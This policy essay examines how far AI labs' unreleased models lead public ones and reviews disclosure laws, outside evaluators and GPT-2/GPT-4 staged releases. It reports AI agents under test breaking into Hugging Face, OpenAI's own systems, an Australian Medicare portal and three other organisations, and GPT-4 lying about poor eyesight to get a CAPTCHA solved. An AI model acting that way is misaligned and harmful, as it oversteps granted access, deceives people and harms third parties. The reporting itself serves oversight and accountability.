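Kaplan found the same pattern at Anthropic. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their index scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

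This weakens the two-month estimate for OpenAI. GPT-4.5 scored lower than o1 on the index even though its loss was 0.028 lower, almost exactly the gap between GPT-6.2 and the unreleased model. OpenAI now trains all its leading models with reinforcement learning, so a reversal like that is less likely today. But Kaplan had no index score for the unreleased model, and the model's loss does not measure how far its later training had progressed.

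OpenAI does not dispute the basic point. Pachocki himself lists as a weakness of the measure that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's capabilities without reducing its loss. METR also analyzed OpenAI's figures and found the relationship between loss and capability unstable, 凤凰网 reports. Since early 2026, OpenAI's loss has fallen roughly four to ten times faster than before, but the rise in capability index scores has not sped up nearly as much.

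Kaplan's two further objections concern what would happen if loss became an official limit. First, developers could make their loss look worse with almost no harm to their business, for example by changing how the final stage of pretraining runs, because customers don't pay for low loss. Faking a low index score would be harder, since it would mean selling a worse product or lying about test results. Second, a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more intensive reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. The first objection also matters for measuring the gap between internal and public models, since loss figures are informative now partly because nobody has had a reason to manipulate them.

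Computing power is also a poor guide to the capabilities a company has not yet released. Another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that the company had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations each, in many cases far fewer, and said that people tend to overestimate the amount. An outsider who watched only for larger training runs could have missed several advances.

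### Anthropic's unreleased models

Kaplan's figures allow a more direct estimate for Anthropic than is possible for OpenAI, because they include index scores for three internal models. 凤凰网 dates the models to August, September and November 2026 and gives their scores as 175.8, 181.8 and 186.3. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, scored 179.4.

The September model was therefore already better than the one the public got on 9 November. This put Anthropic's staff at least six to ten weeks ahead of the public, depending on when in September the model was ready. The estimate is based only on the dates and the scores, with no assumption about the pace of progress.

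By the time Anthropic released Fable 5.2, or soon after, it again had a stronger model internally. This November model, which Kaplan identifies as the strongest in internal use, scored 6.9 points higher than Fable 5.2 on the index, and its loss was 0.012 lower (0.225 against 0.237). The table below gives these gaps, and OpenAI's, in months.

| Measure | Gap | Months at the recent pace | Months at the earlier pace |
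|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, loss | 0.029 | 2.1 | 13 |
| Anthropic, loss | 0.012 | 4.6 | 8 |
| Anthropic, AECI | 6.9 points | 3.6 | 5 |

The recent pace covers Anthropic's public models from Fable 5 in June to Fable 5.2 in November, and the eleven months since GPT-5.2 for OpenAI. The earlier pace comes from models released between late 2022 and 2025. Anthropic's internal models improved faster than its public ones, and using their pace from August to November shrinks the last two gaps to 2.8 and 2.0 months. The two companies measure loss on different test text, so Anthropic's smaller loss figure does not mean its lead is smaller.

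Index scores avoid the main problem with loss because they measure finished models. The August model and Fable 5.2 had nearly the same loss (0.238 and 0.237), but Fable 5.2 scored 3.6 points higher on the index. Later training probably accounts for most of that difference, which a comparison of loss alone would not show.

The index has its own bias, however, because Anthropic tested its Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models as the public can use them. This makes comparisons between the companies unreliable. Fable 5.2's score may also be higher than a customer could obtain, in which case the real gap between Anthropic's staff and its customers is larger than 6.9 points.

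### Whether the hidden models change the trend

Institutions that plan from public models need to know both how far ahead internal models are and how fast they are improving. METR studied the pace of improvement inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, though the company withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

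METR's staff had the index scores of internal models, records of computing use and training efficiency, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with key employees. They compared the pace of improvement in October 2026 with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. Overall, they judged that the pace had doubled on well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a way to check the result, but they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

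METR reached a similar result using the index scores alone. It estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had estimated 1.7 in its documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

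Including the unreleased models changes how the trend looks more than it changes the estimate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi observes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump, after which progress continued at its old rate. That argument is hard to defend once the unreleased models are included, because the trend keeps rising steeply after Mythos. But the difference between the estimates of 1.7 and 1.9 is small compared with the uncertainty, and METR's interval includes both.

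The scores Kaplan published a month later suggest the same. Anthropic's index score rose by 10.5 points in the eight months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. It rose by the same amount in about three months across the three internal models of 2026. That is nearly three times as fast, but three models over three months are weak evidence that this pace will last.

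METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It estimates that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research accounted for around 80% of it, though Infobae notes that this figure is highly uncertain. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees using the best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and one person's speed does not translate directly into the company's.

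OpenAI explains its own acceleration differently. In his post, Pachocki attributes the steep fall in loss during 2026 mostly to long-running research and investment in computing, and to a lesser extent to automation. The two accounts are based on different measures at different companies, so both could be right.

METR says its estimate may be too high because the index favours tasks that are easy to check, people as well as AI contributed to the speed-up, or Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It says the estimate may instead be too low because some growth rates had risen again recently, or index scores have at times understated the models' practical effects.

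In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that the usual measures are too high. He compares test-based forecasts with OpenAI and Google data on how their staff use AI. He says that real work is much messier than test problems, and that the length of task OpenAI's models could complete 80% of the time inside the company grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than popular forecasts implied. He had little data from Anthropic, so his argument does not directly contradict METR's result for that company, but it suggests that a lead of 6.9 index points could overstate the advantage in an ordinary office.

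If METR is right about the pace, a lead of two months now contains almost as much progress as a lead of four months did in early 2025. A school or bank could therefore be right that internal models are "a couple of months ahead" and still be surprised by the next release. METR judged that even Anthropic's own public risk report of August 2026 understated the acceleration under way at the time, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

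### How soon anyone can run a similar model

An institution's head start also depends on how soon someone else offers the same capability. Open-weight models matter most here because their users can remove the safeguards. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of about four months since January 2026.

In April 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released the open-weight model Kimi K2.6. It scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's own version of the capability index, slightly below the 153.5 that Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored on its release five months earlier.

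The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took more than eight months to make that gain, so at its pace the average gap would equal twice the lag that Epoch AI reports. Individual scores are also imprecise. Kimi K2.6's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 148 to 159, which overlaps with GPT-5.5's range.

Suppose a developer's staff start using a model with a new capability two months before its release, and an open-weight model matches it four months after release. An institution that hears of the capability when staff start using the model has at most six months to prepare before anyone can run it without safeguards, compared with four if it hears at release. In the invented example from the previous section, the extra two months would raise the share of organisations that are ready from 60% to 75%. If criminals can misuse the public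 model despite its safeguards, the time to prepare ends at release, which leaves two months for the institution that heard early and none for the one that heard at release.

Others think the followers are further behind. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers, who make most of the leading open-weight models, about six to seven months behind American ones. It estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American work. They train on American models' answers, copy proven efficiency improvements, and buy similar training material more cheaply.

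Adding the internal lead to the open-weight lag, as above, assumes that the lag stays the same however long a developer holds a model back. That may hold, because Chinese companies cannot train on the answers of a model they cannot use. ChinaTalk reasons that if American companies held their models for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose roughly six months of new models to learn from, and the gap between them might hardly change. Most of the extra wait would then add to an institution's head start, if someone had told the institution about the model. Theft, leaked ideas and independent discovery would all shorten that head start.

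### What the estimates leave out

These figures all describe general ability, but institutions usually need to know about a specific capability. A hospital's security team, for example, needs to know whether a model can break into its software. Internal models that are three months ahead of public ones overall could be a year ahead in that skill, or not ahead at all. The hospital could not have learned from a rise in Mythos's average score that the model had become good at hacking.

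Pachocki concedes that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. According to the post, more "transformative capabilities" are likely when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, but nobody can yet name them. At the 2026 pace, the loss of OpenAI's internal models would fall from 0.732 to 0.7 in two to three months, by early 2027. Institutions can use this as a rough date for when unknown capabilities may appear, but they cannot fix anything based on the date alone.

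The measures also don't capture differences in what people are allowed to do with the same model. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are one model with different safeguards, so their loss is identical. But for someone who wants help attacking or defending a computer network, they could differ more than two generations of models do.

Companies can also run their models on a much larger scale than customers can. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Zvi, estimates that AI companies use something like 10,000 times as much computing power internally as an ordinary user has. The number is a loose guess, but a company that runs thousands of copies of a model on one problem may get results that customers cannot, even after the model is released.

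Almost all the evidence comes from two companies that chose what to publish and when. Microsoft has published one figure, for one model. Google, which had some of the strongest models of late 2026, had not begun publishing such evidence by early December, although Zvi and others had called on it to do so.

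## What developers must or choose to disclose about unreleased models

Most of the evidence in the previous section is public because Anthropic, OpenAI or METR chose to publish it. California and the European Union also legally require some disclosures, and New York will from January 2027. These duties start when a company releases a model, when a scheduled report is due, when a model reaches a certain size or general level of ability, or after a serious incident. None starts when a developer discovers a particular new skill in a model, such as breaking into hospital software.

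### The California and New York laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that train a "frontier model", defined as one whose training, including any later fine-tuning, takes more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties.

These larger companies must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model. The report summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. A company deploys a model when it makes it available for a third party to use, unless that party is mainly developing or evaluating it. A developer can therefore give a model to thousands of its own staff, and to testers such as METR, without publishing a report. Restricted access for security partners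 appears to count as deployment, so it should require a public report even while the public cannot use the model. The law sets no minimum notice period, so a company may publish on the morning of release, which would give institutions relying on the report no advance notice.

SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, including models used only internally. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. SB 53 expressly allows the office to share reports of critical incidents with other state agencies and the federal government, but it has no such provision for the internal-use summaries,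 so institutions such as hospitals can't count on learning what is in them.

The summaries also cover only catastrophic risks, meaning those that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Much of what institutions have to prepare for, such as more convincing phishing emails or AI-written coursework, falls well below these thresholds.

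The threshold of 10²⁶ operations may leave out important models. McCandlish disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less computing than that. If the disclosed figure includes all the computing that SB 53 counts, most of those models are not frontier models under the law, and Anthropic's reports on them are voluntary. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after, but it can only recommend changes.

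The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats much of SB 53, including the 10²⁶ threshold, the definition of "deploy" and the quarterly summaries. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will send reports to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Developers need its agreement to change the reporting schedule, and the act explicitly lets it share internal-use summaries with other government bodies.

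The choice of department could matter for preparedness because the department already supervises banks and insurers. An official who learned of a new hacking capability from a developer's summary would work for the same department as the people who inspect banks' cybersecurity. But the act does not require the office to warn anyone, and it exempts the summaries from public disclosure.

California and New York both let companies redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as they describe what kind of material they removed and why. The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation. In New York it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These penalties are small for companies with revenue above $500 million.

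### The European Union

The EU AI Act (2024) requires earlier disclosure. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model reaching "high-impact capabilities", or of learning that it will. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has these capabilities. Developers plan their training runs in advance, so the duty can begin before training ends. The Commission then knows that a large model exists or is coming, but not what it will be able to do.

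Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in 2025. Signatories give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a detailed report on a model's risks and safeguards by the time they put it on the European market. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) contrasts this with California's SB 53, which has developers disclose similar information to the public. European regulators may therefore know more than the Californian public, but this does not necessarily leave European banks better informed than Californian ones.

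It is unclear how far the European rules cover a model that never leaves the company. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start, also exempt purely internal uses that do not affect people's rights and are not essential to providing a product or service to others. A developer could argue that the model its researchers use for coding is an internal tool, but a regulator could reply that the company could not build its commercial models without it. The regulator's argument gets stronger as AI does more of the research.

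| Rules | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Internal-only models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE, transparency report | Release to a third party | The public | By release | Not covered |
| SB 53, internal-use summary | Assessment of catastrophic risk | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or as the developer specifies | Covered |
| RAISE, internal-use summary (from 2027) | Assessment of catastrophic risk | Department of Financial Services | Every three months, or as the office agrees | Covered |
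| EU AI Act, notification | High-impact capabilities, reached or expected | European Commission | Two weeks | Unclear |
| EU code, model report | Entry to the European market | AI Office | By market entry | Unclear |

### What developers publish by choice

System cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's test results and safeguards, are usually the most detailed evidence the public gets. Under SB 53, they can serve as transparency reports. But developers normally publish them only on the day of release.

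Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which need not coincide with a model release. The August 2026 edition disclosed two models that the public could not use. Model 1 was broadly similar to the company's Mythos models. Staff were using Model 2 heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to release, including Model 2.

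Outsiders learned from the report that Model 2 existed, but institutions could have read the evidence about its abilities as showing either a small improvement or a large one. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that the model was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's capability index, or about a month of progress. But on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic was also less confident in its assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in capability.

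The bigger problem for a bank or hospital is that the report leaves cyberattacks out of its main threats, which are AI that acts against its developers' intentions, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Zvi finds the omission odd.

Anthropic included some embarrassing material in its report. It had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its bioweapon filters switched off, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes. The company also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Zvi thought better of Anthropic for volunteering so much, assuming it had not left out the worst. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, could have requested an outside review of the report but did not.

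METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026). In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR noted that most of the relevant tests had become too easy for Claude Opus 4.6, so Anthropic had based its conclusion mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff. METR could compare that conclusion with its own experience of Opus 4.6, which was already public, but no member of the public could do the same for Model 2.

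Periodic reports can also arrive too late. Anthropic published its August report on the 14th, covering events up to 15 July. If the company keeps to a six-month cycle with a one-month lag, and capabilities appear at random times, the delay before a report first mentions one will average about four months and could reach seven. Internal models were probably two to five months ahead of public ones in late 2026, so the public would often be able to use a capability before reading about it. The delay for Model 2 was six weeks at most, because its training happened to finish in July.

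### What outside evaluators can see and publish

Evaluators with access inside the companies can check some of what developers report. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. They also shared private information about the models' capabilities, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a confidential report for each company, and the company decided which non-public facts METR could reveal. The companies had no right to approve the joint public report, and METR considers this an improvement on some earlier arrangements.

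Any participant could withdraw silently before approving the release of its information, so readers cannot tell whether another company took part and then left. Participants could also redact or anonymise what they shared, and METR noted these changes only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It acknowledges that a number of interesting details were removed without a note. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

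Readers had to trust METR's judgement about what mattered. METR was asking whether AI agents could start running inside a company without human knowledge or permission. A detail about how well a model attacked ordinary business software, for example, might have been useful to a bank even if it made no difference to that question. And without comparisons between companies, the bank would not know which company's next release to worry about.

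METR attributes some of this restraint to its need for good working relationships with developers. Lawrence Chan, a former METR employee, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that evaluators have to stay on the companies' "good side" because access is voluntary. Some testers told Axios they now get days with a model before release, down from weeks.

A developer can also limit an investigation by choosing which dates it covers. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the warning signs OpenAI missed in May and June and its agents' break-in to OpenAI's own internal systems on 19 July, so the public account of both comes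 from OpenAI.

Embedded assessors are supposed to reduce outsiders' dependence on what developers choose to disclose. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, an agreement with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

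Anthropic's arrangement gives one evaluator a wide view of the company. OpenAI's brings in more kinds of expertise and makes the company less dependent on one group's judgement, but something important could fall outside all four scopes. Any delay OpenAI requests would also leave institutions less time to prepare.

METR's November assessment of Anthropic suggests that evaluators inside a company can publish much faster than the company does on its own reporting cycle. METR published it a week after finishing the study and revealed two more unreleased models, though Anthropic kept much of the best evidence private.

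The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, also involves outside auditors. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so companies may have to choose their auditors before they know what the audits will cover. An audit of internal controls can establish whether a company follows its own procedures, but a hospital would not necessarily learn from it what the company's newest model can do.

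### How quickly developers told the organisations affected

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents under test gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The dates can be used to check roughly how well notification works when it is obvious whom the developer should warn.

| Affected organisation | Start of unauthorised access | Developer's discovery | First notice from the developer |
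|---|---|---|---|
| Three organisations (Anthropic models) | April, in the earliest case | 23–24 July | 27 July, to the two it could reach |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI models) | July | July | After Hugging Face had detected the intrusion |
| Australian Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI agent) | 18 June | August | 10 September |

Anthropic acted quickly once it began reviewing its test records. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it started the review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. It had found all three incidents by the next day and sent notices three days later. But the earliest incident was by then about three months old, and neither of the two organisations it managed to reach had noticed anything. The congressman Greg Casar (2026) wrote to Amodei that nothing in the company's account suggested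 its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. He also complained that Anthropic had not answered questions about how often its internal models had acted outside their permitted environments in the past year, or whether it had told anyone.

According to OpenAI (2026), Hugging Face's security team had already stopped the intrusion and begun containing the damage when the two companies made contact. OpenAI's security team had also noticed unusual activity. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI team had seen agents reaching the internet without permission about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff on call decided that the test could continue. OpenAI later conceded that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have led it to respond sooner.

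Disclosure was slowest in the Medicare case. An OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines first got into the portal on 18 June. OpenAI discovered this in August and emailed the responsible agency, Services Australia, on 10 September, 84 days after the first access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. OpenAI said it spent the time between discovery and notice "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

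The Australian government was also slow in places. OpenAI had written to a public mailbox that staff checked once a day and that often received hoaxes. Services Australia then took another five days to alert the Australian Cyber Security Centre. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Developers need to know whom to contact with a warning, and institutions need someone who will recognise it as urgent.

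SB 53 would probably not have sped up any of these notices. It generally defines a "critical safety incident" as one involving death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Break-ins like these might not qualify. If one did, the developer would have 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services and, once RAISE is in force, 72 hours to tell New York's new office. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. Neither law requires the developer to tell the organisation whose systems the model entered.

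The EU code is stricter about security, giving signatories five days to send the AI Office an initial report after learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. After criticism over a separate episode, known as the wiki incident, OpenAI argued that neither it nor the AI community had a clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that OpenAI had already signed the EU code.

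OpenAI published its own reporting framework on 16 September, together with six reports. None covered the Medicare breach, which OpenAI had known about since August. According to Tom's Hardware, incidents affecting a third party go on a "Slow Track", for which OpenAI aims to publish an initial notice as soon as possible. There is good reason to delay publication while a victim is still repairing its systems, but that does not justify a delay in telling the victim, who cannot start repairs without knowing about the problem.

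The public also learned more about unreleased models from these accidents than from most planned disclosures. OpenAI revealed in July that an internal research model, working with GPT-5.6 Sol, could break into a real company's systems. OpenAI never intended to release that model and, without the breach, would have had no duty to publish a system card for it.

### Why developers keep capabilities secret

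Competition is the most obvious reason for developers to withhold information about unreleased models. Even announcing that a model can do something new may help a rival decide where to direct its research. But competition is a better reason to hide how a company built a model than to hide what the model can do, since an institution preparing for a capability rarely needs to know the training method.

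Developers also worry that disclosure could help attackers. Anthropic withheld most records of its three incidents to protect the organisations involved, which may still have had unrepaired weaknesses. Casar objected that without those records nobody could check Anthropic's assurance that its normal safeguards would have prevented the incidents. A confidential report would let officials check it without helping attackers.

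The third reason is uncertainty about what a model can do, as with Anthropic's mixed results for Model 2. Such uncertainty makes it reasonable to be cautious about announcing a new capability publicly, but it is a poor reason to wait weeks before telling an organisation that a model has entered its systems, because a developer can correct an early notice later. Both SB 53 and RAISE let developers amend an incident report, and Anthropic published its account within a week of finding the incidents, describing it as its current understanding.

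Embarrassment and legal risk probably also affect what companies disclose, though companies are less likely to give them as reasons. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, and other states asked it to preserve documents. The Next Web cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leadership knew of the wiki incident for weeks and kept it quiet while dealing with the fallout from the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI says its legal team did not discourage an investigation.

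### Reporting capabilities when they first appear

Several proposals would separate disclosure from release. METR wants regular outside assessments of internal AI use to become an industry standard, whether or not a company is about to release a model. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, wrote on X that external deployment is "no longer the important barrier for harm", because a misaligned model could already do damage during training or internal tests. Axios cites his post as part of a case for testing models during training. Charnock and colleagues' proposed summaries would be more useful to institutions, because they would describe sudden advances in specific areas such as hacking.

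Requiring developers to report each important capability soon after discovery would give institutions more time to prepare than reporting on a fixed schedule. Suppose that internal models are 60 days ahead of public ones, that a new capability is equally likely to appear on any day of a 90-day reporting cycle, and that officials warn every institution as soon as they receive a report. In a third of cases, the public would have the capability before the quarterly report arrived. If half of institutions can adapt within 90 days, as in the invented example from earlier, an average of about 13% would be ready before public release. A 15-day reporting deadline would leave 45 days to prepare and more than double the share ready, to 29%, though most institutions would still be late.

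SB 53 already requires large developers to define the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and to review their assessments before using a model extensively inside the company. But crossing a threshold does not start a reporting deadline. New York could create such a deadline without passing another law, because RAISE lets its new office consider further reporting requirements.

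The thresholds are weak because developers write them. Zvi expects that a company whose model technically crossed a threshold in a seemingly harmless way would change the threshold or find a reason to ignore it. This is easier when models have outgrown the tests, because nobody can say exactly when a model crossed the threshold. Thresholds for catastrophic risks would also miss the capabilities that matter to most schools and many businesses. A reporting duty useful to them would need lower thresholds for specific skills and an official whose job included passing on the warning.

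## What staged release achieved for GPT-2 and GPT-4

OpenAI kept GPT-2 (in 2019) and GPT-4 (in 2022–23) from the public for more than six months each while it studied the risks. Both models were far weaker than today's, and no law required OpenAI to disclose anything about them. But enough time has passed to compare what OpenAI feared with what happened, and to ask who prepared during the wait.

### GPT-2's four releases

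OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could continue an opening sentence for several coherent paragraphs. However, users often needed a few tries to get a good result, and the model sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water. OpenAI at first released only a much smaller version, then released three larger ones over nine months.

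| Month in 2019 | Size of version released | Other material |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Large sets of sample text from all four versions |
| August | 774 million | Technical report, and a legal agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained why the company withheld the full GPT-2 model. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing emails. It knew that other researchers could build an equivalent model, but hoped that fewer would do so at first and that the field would have time to discuss what to publish. In May it added that releasing models in stages would give people time to study them and see the effects of the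 previous release. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes a broader hope that society would use the time to adapt.

OpenAI also shared the larger versions privately with selected partners, and by August it had named four. Cornell University was studying whether people believed the model's text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies was studying how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon was looking for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin was testing whether software could still detect the text after the model had further training on a specialised subject.

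### What the partners found

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell asked people to judge news stories. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group found GPT-2's stories credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected the stories from the model's outputs, as a propagandist would, so the 72% measures what a human and GPT-2 could do together. The methods appendix to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020) describes a survey round with 125 people for each version of a story about North Korea. If the 72% came from a group of that size, its margin of error was about eight percentage points.

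The Cornell team also compared model sizes. On a ten-point credibility scale, the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI cited the small difference between the last two as a reason to release the full model, since the public already had one that was nearly as convincing. But according to the appendix, the team surveyed people about each model on a different date, so differences between the groups of respondents could have made the gap look larger or smaller than it was.

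The results on detection were discouraging. OpenAI's own program detected about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would need at least 99.9% accuracy. Suppose a website receives a million posts, 10,000 of them machine-written, and the program also wrongly flags 5% of the human ones. It would flag 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 human ones, so about five in six of the flagged posts would be human-written. At 99.9% accuracy, fewer than one in ten flagged posts would be human-written.

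Researchers at Middlebury trained versions of GPT-2 that wrote propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. This showed that extremists could misuse the model. By November, OpenAI had found no strong evidence that anyone was doing so, though it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

### Who used the nine months

AI researchers made the most use of the time that staged release gave. The company Hugging Face and a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI adopted similar staged releases for their own models. OpenAI testified to Congress in June about synthetic media and began working with the Partnership on AI, an industry and research group, on rules for publishing risky research. Programmers built products, including a tool that completes code, on the smaller versions of GPT-2.

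The delay produced awareness and research, but there is no sign of completed action by any institution outside AI. In its August and November accounts, OpenAI named no newspaper, social media company, election authority or school that had adopted a detector, trained its staff or rewritten a rule. OpenAI had invited potentially affected organisations to contact it through an online form, but the four partners it named were all academic.

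Institutions also had only about six months, rather than nine, to prepare before a model of GPT-2's full size was public. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. One person who trained a model of the same size decided not to release it, partly because, according to *Addendum*, doing so would have undermined the message he wanted to send. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling built a 1.5-billion-parameter model with about $50,000 of cloud computing and published it later that month. The students argued that many others could do the same, and that defenders needed such models because they were the best tool for spotting generated text.

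Jack Clark, who co-wrote OpenAI's announcement, suspects that fewer people would have replicated GPT-2 if OpenAI had released it without delay, because fewer would have wanted to prove the company wrong (Clark, 2024, *Import AI 375*). The Brown students' post supports him to some extent, since the students wanted to show that OpenAI's strategy wrongly assumed the model was hard to replicate. Clark adds that training such a model cost perhaps $100,000 in 2019 and $500 five years later, so no developer could have kept the capability scarce for long.

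A staged release can also fail much faster. In 2022, Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on the company's computers before publishing the model's parameters. The parameters leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Serious research on a model's social effects usually takes weeks or months.

### GPT-4's seven months

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023, 195 to 225 days later. Unlike GPT-2, it stayed secret for most of that time, and OpenAI never published its parameters, so outsiders could not copy it in the same way.

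Outside experts were among the first people to get access to GPT-4. OpenAI began recruiting them in August 2022 and eventually engaged more than 50, in fields including cybersecurity, chemistry, law, education and healthcare, according to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). One connected the model to chemical databases and a purchasing tool, and used it to find commercially available substitutes for a leukaemia drug. Someone could have used the same method to look for substitutes for a dangerous compound. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire money and computing power without help. It could not, although during one task it persuaded a hired worker to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to have poor eyesight. The centre had access only to earlier versions, and the final one improved on some of the weaknesses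 that had limited them.

OpenAI used the testers' findings to improve its monitoring and to train the model to refuse more harmful requests. The seven months therefore made GPT-4 safer, but they did little to prepare the institutions it would affect. For example, OpenAI warned in its report that several banks relying on GPT-4 to judge economic risks might all make the same mistake, but banks could not read this until the day of release.

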